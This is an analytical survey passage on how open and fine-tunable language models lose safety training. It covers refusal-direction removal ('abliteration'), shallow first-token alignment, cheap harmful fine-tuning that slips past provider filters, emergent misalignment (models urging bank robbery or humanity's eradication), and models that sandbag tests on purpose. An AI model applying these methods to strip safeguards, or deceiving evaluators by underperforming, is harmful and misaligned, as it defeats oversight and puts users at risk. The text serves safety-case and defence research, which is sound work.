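The new activation has no component along r, since 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. The operation leaves the part at right angles to r unchanged, including information such as what the request is about. A harmless request with activation (4.6, −2.2) extends only 1 unit along r and ends up at (4, −3). The operation moves the harmful activation 9 units and the harmless one only 1 unit, which helps explain why general ability declines so little.

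Arditi and colleagues showed that a single edit to the weights has exactly the same effect, because the edited model can no longer produce anything along r. The edit to each matrix has rank one, like the smallest LoRA, and requires no training or examples of harmful answers. People who share such models call the method abliteration.

The edit works better in some settings than in others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with only 23 per cent when it also received Meta's default instructions to behave safely, but with 80 per cent without them. The second figure is the relevant one for open weights, because whoever runs the model decides what instructions it receives.

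Whether newer models keep more of their refusals than older ones depends on the model and the editing method. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares newer open models with their predecessors. After removal of the refusal direction, the newer Olmo kept much more of its refusal behavior than the older one, the newer Qwen and Gemma models kept somewhat more, and the newer Mistral Small kept no more. With a different editing method, the order changed, and the newer Gemma kept less than its predecessor. So a developer can't assume that a model's refusals will survive just because the model is recent.

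### More than one direction

Later work suggests that "one direction" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model lacks the ability, and finds a different direction for each. Adding any of these directions has much the same effect on how often a model refuses, but erasing one leaves parts of the refusal mechanism in place. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds share a common core and each also has features of its own. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

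The refusal claim still fails, because erasing one direction is often enough to make a model comply. But the existence of other directions means that a model may keep some tendency to refuse after the edit, and that defenders need to protect more than one direction.

The edit also has side effects that the usual benchmarks miss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes a test of two open models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on a decision task with nothing to refuse. The original models completed all 10,800 decisions without refusing, so any change had to be a by-product of the edit. The edited models decided differently, and the edit made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. These shifts probably matter little to someone who only wants answers to forbidden questions, but they matter more to a business that uses one of these models to make decisions.

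### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly affects the opening words of a model's answer.

Refusals are highly uniform. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time. When they supplied the opening of a refusal for the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, the share of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 per cent for Llama and from 85 to 1 per cent for Gemma. In the text a base model is trained on, an apology is rarely followed by a full set of instructions, so a developer can make the model look safe just by training it to begin with a refusal.

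They also compared the next-token probabilities of the base and safety-trained models at each position in harmful answers. The gap was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. The safety-trained models were more likely to continue a harmful answer when more of it was already written, and the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

A little arithmetic shows why this makes removal cheap. A model's probability of giving an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it:

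P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the opening of a harmful answer and, once the answer has begun, 0.2 to the rest. The probability of the full answer is then 0.1. If safety training lowers the probability of the opening to 0.001, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.0002, and the model looks 500 times safer. But the probability of the rest, given the opening, is still 0.2, so fine-tuning only has to restore the probability of the opening.

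Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tested it after every second update of the weights. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22 per cent after two updates, 76 per cent after four and 88 per cent after six. The model's probabilities changed most for the first few tokens of an answer.

They attribute the shallowness to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't normally start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse to continue, so the model sees no examples of stopping halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own attempts. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so there is almost nothing for the training to correct.

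This shallowness results from common training methods, and developers can change it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training made the suppression of unsafe text almost three times as strong well into the answer. Guo and colleagues also found the same concentration on the first few tokens when they compared models on harmless text, which suggests that much of the training after the base model is shallow, not just safety training.

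### Refusal in one place, damage in another

If refusal depends on a few directions and a few opening words, it might be possible to find the part of the network responsible and protect it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on six models from four families.

They first removed the models' refusals by fine-tuning. Then they ran the original and the altered model on the same text, and copied the original's activations at a single layer into the altered one. This had little effect at shallow layers, but at a certain depth refusal came back quite suddenly. The depth was much the same each time they repeated the experiment. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was around layer 15 of 32.

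This result suggests that refusal sits in that region. To test this, Lee and colleagues locked the network up to and including the region, which meant the first 18 layers in Llama, and repeated the fine-tuning on the remaining layers with 100 harmful examples. Llama then refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 92 to 96 per cent before any attack. The other five models also ended up refusing almost nothing. When the researchers repeated the copying experiment on the newly damaged Llama, refusal returned only at layers 27 and 28. The locked layers were unchanged, so the fine-tuning had done its damage in later layers.

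A second measurement helps explain this. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations, and it still worked on the altered model. Given one request of each kind, it ranked the harmful one higher between 75 and 99.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model and layer. But base models without any safety training separated the two kinds almost as well as their safety-trained versions, so the ability to tell harmful requests apart comes largely from pretraining. *Minionese* cites a compatible finding from a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and can go on representing a request as harmful while they comply with it.

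These results suggest that safety training mainly connects the base model's existing recognition that a request is harmful to a particular way of starting the answer. The connection runs through many layers, and fine-tuning can break it at any of several points. The refusal direction is one of these points, since erasing it stops models from refusing, but protecting it leaves the others exposed. Locking the layers did help against very small amounts of harmful data. On Llama, refusal survived ten harmful examples but had collapsed by twenty-five.

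### Willingness and ability

These methods change whether a model answers harmful requests, but they don't teach it anything about weapons or hacking. The quality of its answers depends on what it had already learned. When a table shows harmful answers rising from 0 to 99 per cent, it is easy to mistake how often the model answers for how dangerous it is.

Let w be the share of harmful requests that a model attempts, and a the share of those attempts that would really help someone do harm. The share of harmful requests that get real help is then w × a. Suppose an attack removes refusals, raising w from 0.05 to 0.99 and leaving a unchanged. If the model knows little and a is 0.02, real help rises from 0.1 to about 2 per cent of requests. If a is 0.6, the same attack at the same price raises it from 3 to about 59 per cent.

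Most of the studies above measure w. Searching for phrases like "I cannot" detects refusals but doesn't measure the quality of the answers given instead, and a judge that rates harmfulness doesn't usually check whether the instructions would work. An answer that isn't a refusal also isn't necessarily harmful. When Lee and colleagues locked the layers, refusals still vanished, but a separate classifier rated fewer answers as unsafe in all six models. In one, the unsafe share fell from around 90 per cent to between 23 and 63 per cent. Many of the answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe contained legal or ethical warnings.

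Lermen and colleagues made the same distinction in 2023. They thought the models of the time had limited potential for misuse, but warned that later ones would probably be much more dangerous. Their warning matters more now because open models have improved. NPR cites an estimate from the International AI Safety Report that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Each gain in general ability also benefits anyone who strips the refusals, since stripping them reduces ability so little.

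A developer can act on a model's ability (a) instead of its willingness (w). According to the Financial Times, OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on data from which it had removed dangerous material. Guo and colleagues could make gpt-oss-20b much more willing to comply, but this would not give it knowledge it had never had. The ability claim concerns how much knowledge such filtering leaves out and what it would take to restore it.

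### What is left of the refusal claim

For open-weight models, the refusal claim is false at any budget worth considering. Suppose the claim requires a refusal rate R of 95 per cent. In 2023, it cost less than $200 to bring Llama 2-Chat 70B below that rate, and a year later it cost a few dollars to remove the safety training from its successor. Where someone has already published a copy with the refusals removed, the only expense is downloading it. A developer could defend the claim only by setting R very low or by limiting B to accidents, such as a few harmful examples that slip into a customer's data.

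This evidence comes from models of up to about 72 billion parameters, and the largest open models have many more. An attacker would need more memory and money to alter those. But the methods worked throughout the range that researchers tested, from under one billion parameters upwards, and nothing in the results suggests that size protects a model. Google has called abliteration a known challenge for all open models. Defences against fine-tuning might make removing refusals harder, but a safety case would have to show that they do. Without such evidence, a developer who releases weights should assume that users will have a version that never refuses, and base the safety case on what that version can do.

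The situation is less clear for closed models. Nobody outside the company can edit their weights, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke access to the resulting model. Neither safeguard works against someone who steals the weights.

For customers, much depends on whether the provider's checks work, and published results are mixed. In 2023 OpenAI's checks flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 openly harmful training examples. GPT-4 classified all 100 as harmful when prompted, so better screening was evidently possible. But their ten examples without explicitly harmful content passed every screening system they tried, including GPT-4, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 87 per cent. After Zhan and colleagues reported their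 attack, OpenAI added filters that blocked some harmful requests but still let the training examples through.

Guo and colleagues' attacks show that in 2026 some commercial services still accepted training data that weakened refusals. However, the three commercial models were small and inexpensive, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still responded safely to about half of the harmful requests. It is unclear whether the same approach would work on a company's most capable model, and whether the company would notice in time.

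## Safety lost through ordinary or narrow fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions or old support emails may weaken its safety training without meaning to. The refusal claim covers this case too, because it applies to every procedure within the budget, whatever the person intended.

### Harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data not designed to do damage. They used two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers and, for Llama-2-7b-Chat only, a collection of questions about pictures. They trained each model on the data for one pass. The table gives the share of their 330 harmful requests that got the worst-rated answers.

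| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First set of instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Second set of instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Questions about pictures | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The damage was much less than the 88.8 per cent that ten harmful examples caused in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it was uneven. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently succeeded more often than others, so an average over all subjects can hide a serious failure in one.

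Later studies also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can reduce safety, though the size of the loss varies a lot. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, harmless data without the added alteration accounted for little of the drop in safe responses on one set of requests and for most of it on another. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) found that harmless data made answers more harmful in several categories.

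*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined five published models that other people had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Four of them answered at most 1 per cent of plainly harmful requests, and the fifth, a finance version of Google's Gemma 2, answered 21 per cent. On harmful requests about their own field, the five answered between 8 and 72 per cent. These figures describe the models only after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the problem the fine-tuning caused. But they show that a model can pass a general test of refusals and still answer harmful requests about the field where people will use it.

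Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training because the new data never exercises it, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. The shallowness of safety training would make either more likely, since almost every ordinary example shows the model complying from the first word. Chhabra and colleagues found that the signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker in the medical version of Llama 2 than in the original. The loss came almost entirely from earlier layers passing on less of the signal, rather than from the weights of the layer they measured.

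### From insecure code to bank robbery

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault can also make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Matched control models did not do this (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *An Emergent Mirage*).

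In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment and extended the finding to ordinary advice. They wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o produce correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

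All the sets of wrong advice made the model misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than blatantly wrong advice, and it is also harder for a data checker to spot. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code, three quarters of the data had to be wrong.

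The effect isn't simply a loss of safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the normal version.

Emergent misalignment doesn't require a large model or an expensive training run. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it in models as small as half a billion parameters, and also by training a single rank-1 LoRA on one weight matrix. Models of 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time while staying 99 per cent coherent. Their coherence matters because a model that training has merely broken can also say alarming things.

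### How well the finding has held up

The 2026 replications mostly confirm that the effect exists. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 1,344 answers from each of three fine-tuned models to questions outside their training fields. The models trained on bad medical advice and bad sports advice each gave misaligned answers 27 per cent of the time, and the model trained on bad financial advice did so 35 per cent of the time. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment.

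Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even when the training data contains no harmful content. *Position* (2026), which argues that this field needs stronger evidence, describes models trained to express odd but harmless preferences. Models trained on unusual aesthetic tastes gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9 per cent), and those trained on scatological tastes gave 47 out of 1,039 (4.5 per cent). For comparison, it cites a rate of 4.0 per cent from another study that used deliberately bad code.

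An AI judge usually scores the answers behind these percentages, and the researchers choose the cut-off below which an answer counts as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and many studies have used fewer than ten questions. They also found that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. The rates of 4 and 40 per cent therefore don't show that one training set is ten times as dangerous as another.

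### Why a narrow fault spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters the model learned in pretraining. They used a tool that splits a model's activations into about 2.1 million directions, called features, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. Ten of these had an especially strong influence on misalignment. The strongest was most active on text by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

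On this account, fine-tuning makes a bad character more likely because such a character would give the bad answers in the training data. The model then also shows that character's other habits. A simplified calculation shows how few bad answers this could take. Suppose a model treats each answer as coming from either a careful adviser or a saboteur, with starting odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the adviser. If the adviser gives dangerous advice 1 per cent of the time and the saboteur 50 per cent, each dangerous answer multiplies the saboteur's odds by 50. After two such answers, the odds are 2,500 to 999 in favour of the saboteur. A correct answer roughly halves the saboteur's odds, which fits the clean results for the controls. Training rewards the same shift, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

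Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination.

A rival explanation is that misalignment spreads through ordinary generalisation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased.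 They grouped questions before averaging and chose the layer with the strongest correlation, so predictions for a single question are probably less reliable. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as computer code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5 per cent on average.

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence against a wholesale switch to an evil character. When they prompted a model to play such a character, its harmfulness didn't depend on distance from any training data. They also found that removing an insecure-code model's misalignment direction from a medical model made the medical model worse.

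The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Li and colleagues suggest. The experiments with features show that some directions learned in pretraining do cause misalignment, while the distance measurements show that fine-tuning doesn't bring them out equally everywhere. Wang and colleagues themselves found that different training sets activate different mixtures of features. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning can predict which questions will draw misaligned answers afterwards, so a company could aim its tests at those questions.

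### What a refusal test misses

The refusal claim is about harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment shows up in answers to harmless ones. A fine-tuned model could refuse 95 per cent of requests for help with a crime, enough to satisfy the claim, and still suggest a crime to someone who only asked how to earn money. Rao and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a standard test of harmful requests showed no strong sign of it.

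A safety case that relies on the refusal claim therefore needs a further condition:

For every procedure p within B, p(M) gives harmful answers to ordinary requests at a rate of at most H.

This condition is harder to test than the refusal claim because "ordinary requests" covers almost everything. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on programming tasks. These models scored zero on the 44 questions, but on other tests they were more likely to pretend to have used tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks when that helped them reach a goal.

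Measuring a model's activations may give earlier warning of misalignment. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. The company that runs a fine-tuning service can measure this, but a customer who sees only the model's answers cannot.

### Repair and prevention

A little further training can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, after which 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned. In tests of a broader set of misbehaviours, every kind declined, though some stayed above their original level. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write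 insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

Rao and colleagues' misaligned model at first seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They used a different model and different data, so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but a company shouldn't assume that a small amount of good data will always fix a misaligned model.

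Lost refusals have been harder to restore this way. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless data had raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of refusals into that data, the rate was still 19.7 per cent, and using 1,000 examples did not lower it further.

Chhabra and colleagues restore refusals without any training, by reversing the idea behind abliteration. Where abliteration removes the part of an activation x that lies along the refusal direction r, their edit to the weights adds to it:

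x′ = x + α(x̃·r)r

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and x̃ is the part of x that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. A harmless request should have a small x̃, so the edit should barely affect it. If α is 0.1 and x̃·r is 9 for a harmful request and 1 for a harmless one, the edit pushes the harmful request 0.9 units towards refusal and the harmless one 0.1 units.

The edit worked very well on the finance version of Gemma 2, cutting harmful answers to finance requests from 72 to 7 per cent. Wrongful refusals of harmless instructions rose by only 1.3 percentage points, but the model lost 5 points on one test of general ability. On the finance version of Llama 2, the edit cut harmful answers to finance requests only from 8.5 to 7 per cent. Chhabra and colleagues also tested jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), knowledge of the field and long conversations.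 None of these tests measures harmful answers to ordinary questions.

Goel and colleagues instead try to prevent the loss during fine-tuning. Their method, a form of regularization, penalises the model for moving away from the original, and adjusts the penalty to the risk:

loss = (1 − β) × error on the new examples + β × distance from the original model

A classifier or a second model estimates from 0 to 1 how harmful each batch of examples is, and β rises with that estimate. If β ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, harmless recipes can change the model almost freely, while instructions for making poison hardly change it.

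Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples brought the rate of harmful answers in five small models to about 97 per cent. The adaptive penalty kept it between 2 and 9 per cent, and a fixed constraint kept it between 4 and 14 per cent, so most of the benefit came from constraining the training at all. The adaptive penalty only helps when the person doing the training wants to use it. It therefore suits a fine-tuning service, but someone with the weights could train without it.

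Goel and colleagues tested how far the protection carries over using five safety benchmarks, all of which measure harmful answers to risky requests. The method may also be weakest against emergent misalignment, because the risk estimator could rate subtly wrong car advice or insecure code as harmless, resulting in only a light penalty. According to Domingues and colleagues, earlier attempts to prevent emergent misalignment with regularization reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Some other interventions only hid it, leaving models that passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data or contained some other trigger.

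### What a seller of fine-tuning has to test

A company that sells fine-tuning usually has good safety tests of the original model M, but its customers use the fine-tuned model p(M). Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils and trusts the original model's safety record. The pupils would be using a model that those tests did not cover, even though neither the school nor the company had been reckless and the company's data checks had found no problems.

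The company can still use the original tests as a baseline. It has both sets of weights, so it can run the same questions on each and attribute the difference to the fine-tuning. It should test refusals in the customer's field as well as in general, and add ordinary questions, including some close to the training data. The statistical rule about 300 random draws works better here than for attack procedures, because ordinary users aren't searching for the rare failure. 300 harmless answers to questions drawn from the customer's expected use would therefore be good evidence. A program can run that test after every fine-tuning job, and the company has to repeat it after any repair, since a repair also changes the weights.

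## Surfacing an ability the model already has

The ability claim is most fragile when a model already has the dangerous ability but its test scores don't show it, because an attacker then doesn't need to teach the model anything new. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent abilities out of models many times, sometimes long after release.

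*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes the distinction between competence and performance more precise. It defines a model as having an ability if the model would do the task well given some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating French words could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. Prompts can also hide an ability by accident. The paper cites a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

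This definition of possession excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning can elicit but no prompt can. The ability claim has to cover those too, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model.

### The old ability under the new one

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to an old ability when fine-tuning seems to replace it. They used very small models and artificial tasks so that they would know which abilities each model had learned.

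In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how often the letter a occurs in a string, with almost no practice at counting b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get these right with its old ability, by counting the a's and adding one. This method correctly gives 4 for a string with three a's and four b's, but it also gives 4 when there are three a's and seven b's. The fine-tuned model did badly on strings that broke the pattern, as expected if it was counting the a's and adding one.

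Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an existing ability a wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and damaged its new skill. A simple classifier could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations.

Further training on the old task revived the ability, though the speed depended on pretraining. A model pretrained to count both letters counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 training steps, while a model with almost no pretraining on b took about 3,000. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, so revival in this harder case saved only a third of the training. Fine-tuning can also do more than add a wrapper. It altered the way the model computed its answer when it changed the weights in larger steps and the data offered no shortcut.

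A second experiment is closer to what a developer does when trying to delete an ability. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories, some of them with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. After one version of this treatment, 12 per cent of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen any. A test that only counted twists could not have told the two models apart. The researchers then trained both models to write twists:

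| Training steps | Model trained to stop writing twists | Model that had never seen twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The treated model was clearly ahead at first, but the other model caught up with enough training. The percentages are noisy, though. Another treated model fell from 88 per cent after 30 steps to 50 per cent after 300.

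### Abilities behind a password

Nobody has a complete list of a full-sized model's abilities, so a tester who fails to find one can't tell whether the model lacks it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They used the password to measure what each model could do, then fine-tuned it without the password and measured how much of that performance came back.

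On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about this work, one of the researchers explains that each multiple-choice example provides basically one token of information. With four options, that is at most two bits, far less than a worked solution provides.

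Demonstrations from one area often unlocked abilities in others. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered performance on the rest, and training on one task could unlock a different task, even when the researchers had used separate passwords. Results were less consistent across exam subjects. Demonstrations from a field where the researchers had hidden nothing were not very effective. An attacker who lacks examples of the dangerous task might therefore be able to unlock it with examples of a related one, but only if the same kind of lock covers both.

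### Poor examples, or none

Fine-tuning was less successful when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models then did better than Llama 7B but often remained well below their hidden level, however many answers they were trained on. A model can therefore score low after such training and still have considerable hidden ability. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tried to draw out Claude 3's knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

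Correct demonstrations can also be poor training data for a particular model. In one task, the model had to explain the mistake in a piece of code. Fine-tuning on reference explanations left its performance far below the hidden level, probably because the locked model couldn't reproduce such explanations well. The locked model had learned to imitate another model when it saw the password, and fine-tuning on that other model's answers closed the gap. Someone testing a real model has no such answers to train on. Goemans and colleagues anticipated this problem in their safety case template.

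A tester who has no demonstrations but can mark answers right or wrong can use reinforcement learning. Researchers dispute whether this can create new abilities, but it can't strengthen a correct answer that the model never produces. If a locked model solves 5 per cent of problems, 1,000 attempts give training about 50 successes to strengthen. If it solves one problem in 10,000, the chance of even one success in 1,000 attempts is less than 10 per cent.

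In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated sometimes succeeded. It did much worse on mathematics, where the weak model was very bad. When a model imitated random text, there were no successes to reinforce.

Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide abilities using a method that withstands elicitation better than ordinary password-locking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone still brought out the real ability of both these models and ordinary password-locked ones, but steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning brought out what the more resistant models had hidden, so a tester who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models could not write the code. They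 also found that combining methods helped, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever the tester has the access.

### Models that underperform on purpose

In these experiments, the testers knew that the model was hiding something. Testers were not told this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two of them, based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, underperformed on some tests by imitating an 8-billion-parameter one. The other three were honest, though two of them had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the underperformers.

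In the first phase, the second team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. After 160 hours of work, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It judged each honest model more than 90 per cent likely to be underperforming, and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was one of the two underperformers. One of the honest models was a copy of the small Llama with idle layers added to make it look larger. The team expected better results from a model that size and mistook its poor performance for deception.

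The team did somewhat better once it could fine-tune. It trained the models on a single correct demonstration of a test question, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose on multiple tests, surpassing those it achieved with its password, and the team became 96 per cent sure that Cedar had been underperforming. The team ran out of time for some of the training it needed and ended with two correct classifications out of five.

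The other underperformer, Oak, hid its ability only in capture-the-flag exercises, the kind of test that Goemans and colleagues propose for cyberattacks. After the game, the researchers found that showing Oak one worked example raised its score on these exercises by about 35 percentage points. That is about twice the 17-point margin in the earlier example of the ability claim.

But Oak's password raised its score on these exercises by only 13 points, so the training brought out more than the first team had deliberately hidden. Honest models showed similar gains, which made underperformers hard to identify. One honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small Llama gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 per cent, but the opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.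 A jump after fine-tuning is therefore good reason to doubt the ability claim, but it doesn't show whether the model was concealing an ability, had been badly prompted, or had just memorised a solution.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that underperformance is easier to remove than to detect. This is useful for a safety case, which needs the model's true score after training but doesn't have to explain why the first score was low. But the training has to include the right task. Training Cedar on science questions raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points because Cedar underperformed on almost every task, but training Oak on other tasks hardly affected its capture-the-flag score. A developer who fine-tunes on a harmless substitute could therefore miss an ability that the model withholds only on the dangerous task.

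Training the two models not to refuse didn't help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but test performance generally declined. This suggests that when OpenAI tests a version without refusals under its *Preparedness Framework*, a low score can't be due to refusal but could still be due to deliberate underperformance. Some earlier studies did bring out hidden abilities this way, often with training data closer to the test questions.

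Many hazardous tasks have no good demonstrations to train on, so it matters whether reinforcement learning could also surface an ability the model already has. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform and report in *Exploration Hacking* that some kept their low scores through reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning on good examples recovered the ability.

### How little of the model has to change

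If fine-tuning mostly gives access to something already present, changing a tiny part of the model should be enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training a limited number of randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50 per cent of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. By comparison, even rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

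Donoway and colleagues found that a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, describes how recovery grows with the number of trained parameters. If the horizontal axis is the logarithm of that number, the curve can be written as

share of the gap recovered = 1 / (1 + (h/n)ᵇ)

Here n is the number of trained parameters, h is the number that recovers half the gap, and b sets how steep the curve is. For example, h could be 100 and b could be 0.64. These values are invented, but they give results in line with the published ranges. For 1,000 parameters, (100/1,000) to the power 0.64 is 0.23, so training recovers 1/1.23, or 81 per cent, of the gap. If the pretrained model scores 30 per cent on some test and full fine-tuning brings it to 80, training 1,000 parameters would bring it to about 71.

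| Parameters trained | Share of the gap recovered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 39% |
| 100 | 50% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 79% |

Most of the improvement in this example comes between 10 and 1,000 parameters, where the score rises by more than 30 points. The last tenfold increase in parameters adds only about two points.

Training so few parameters limits how much the model could have learned. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. A general skill in mathematics or programming could not fit in that space, so most of the improvement must have come from the weights that stayed fixed. *Bits That Count* reaches a similar conclusion by measuring information directly. Its abstract reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best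 performance.

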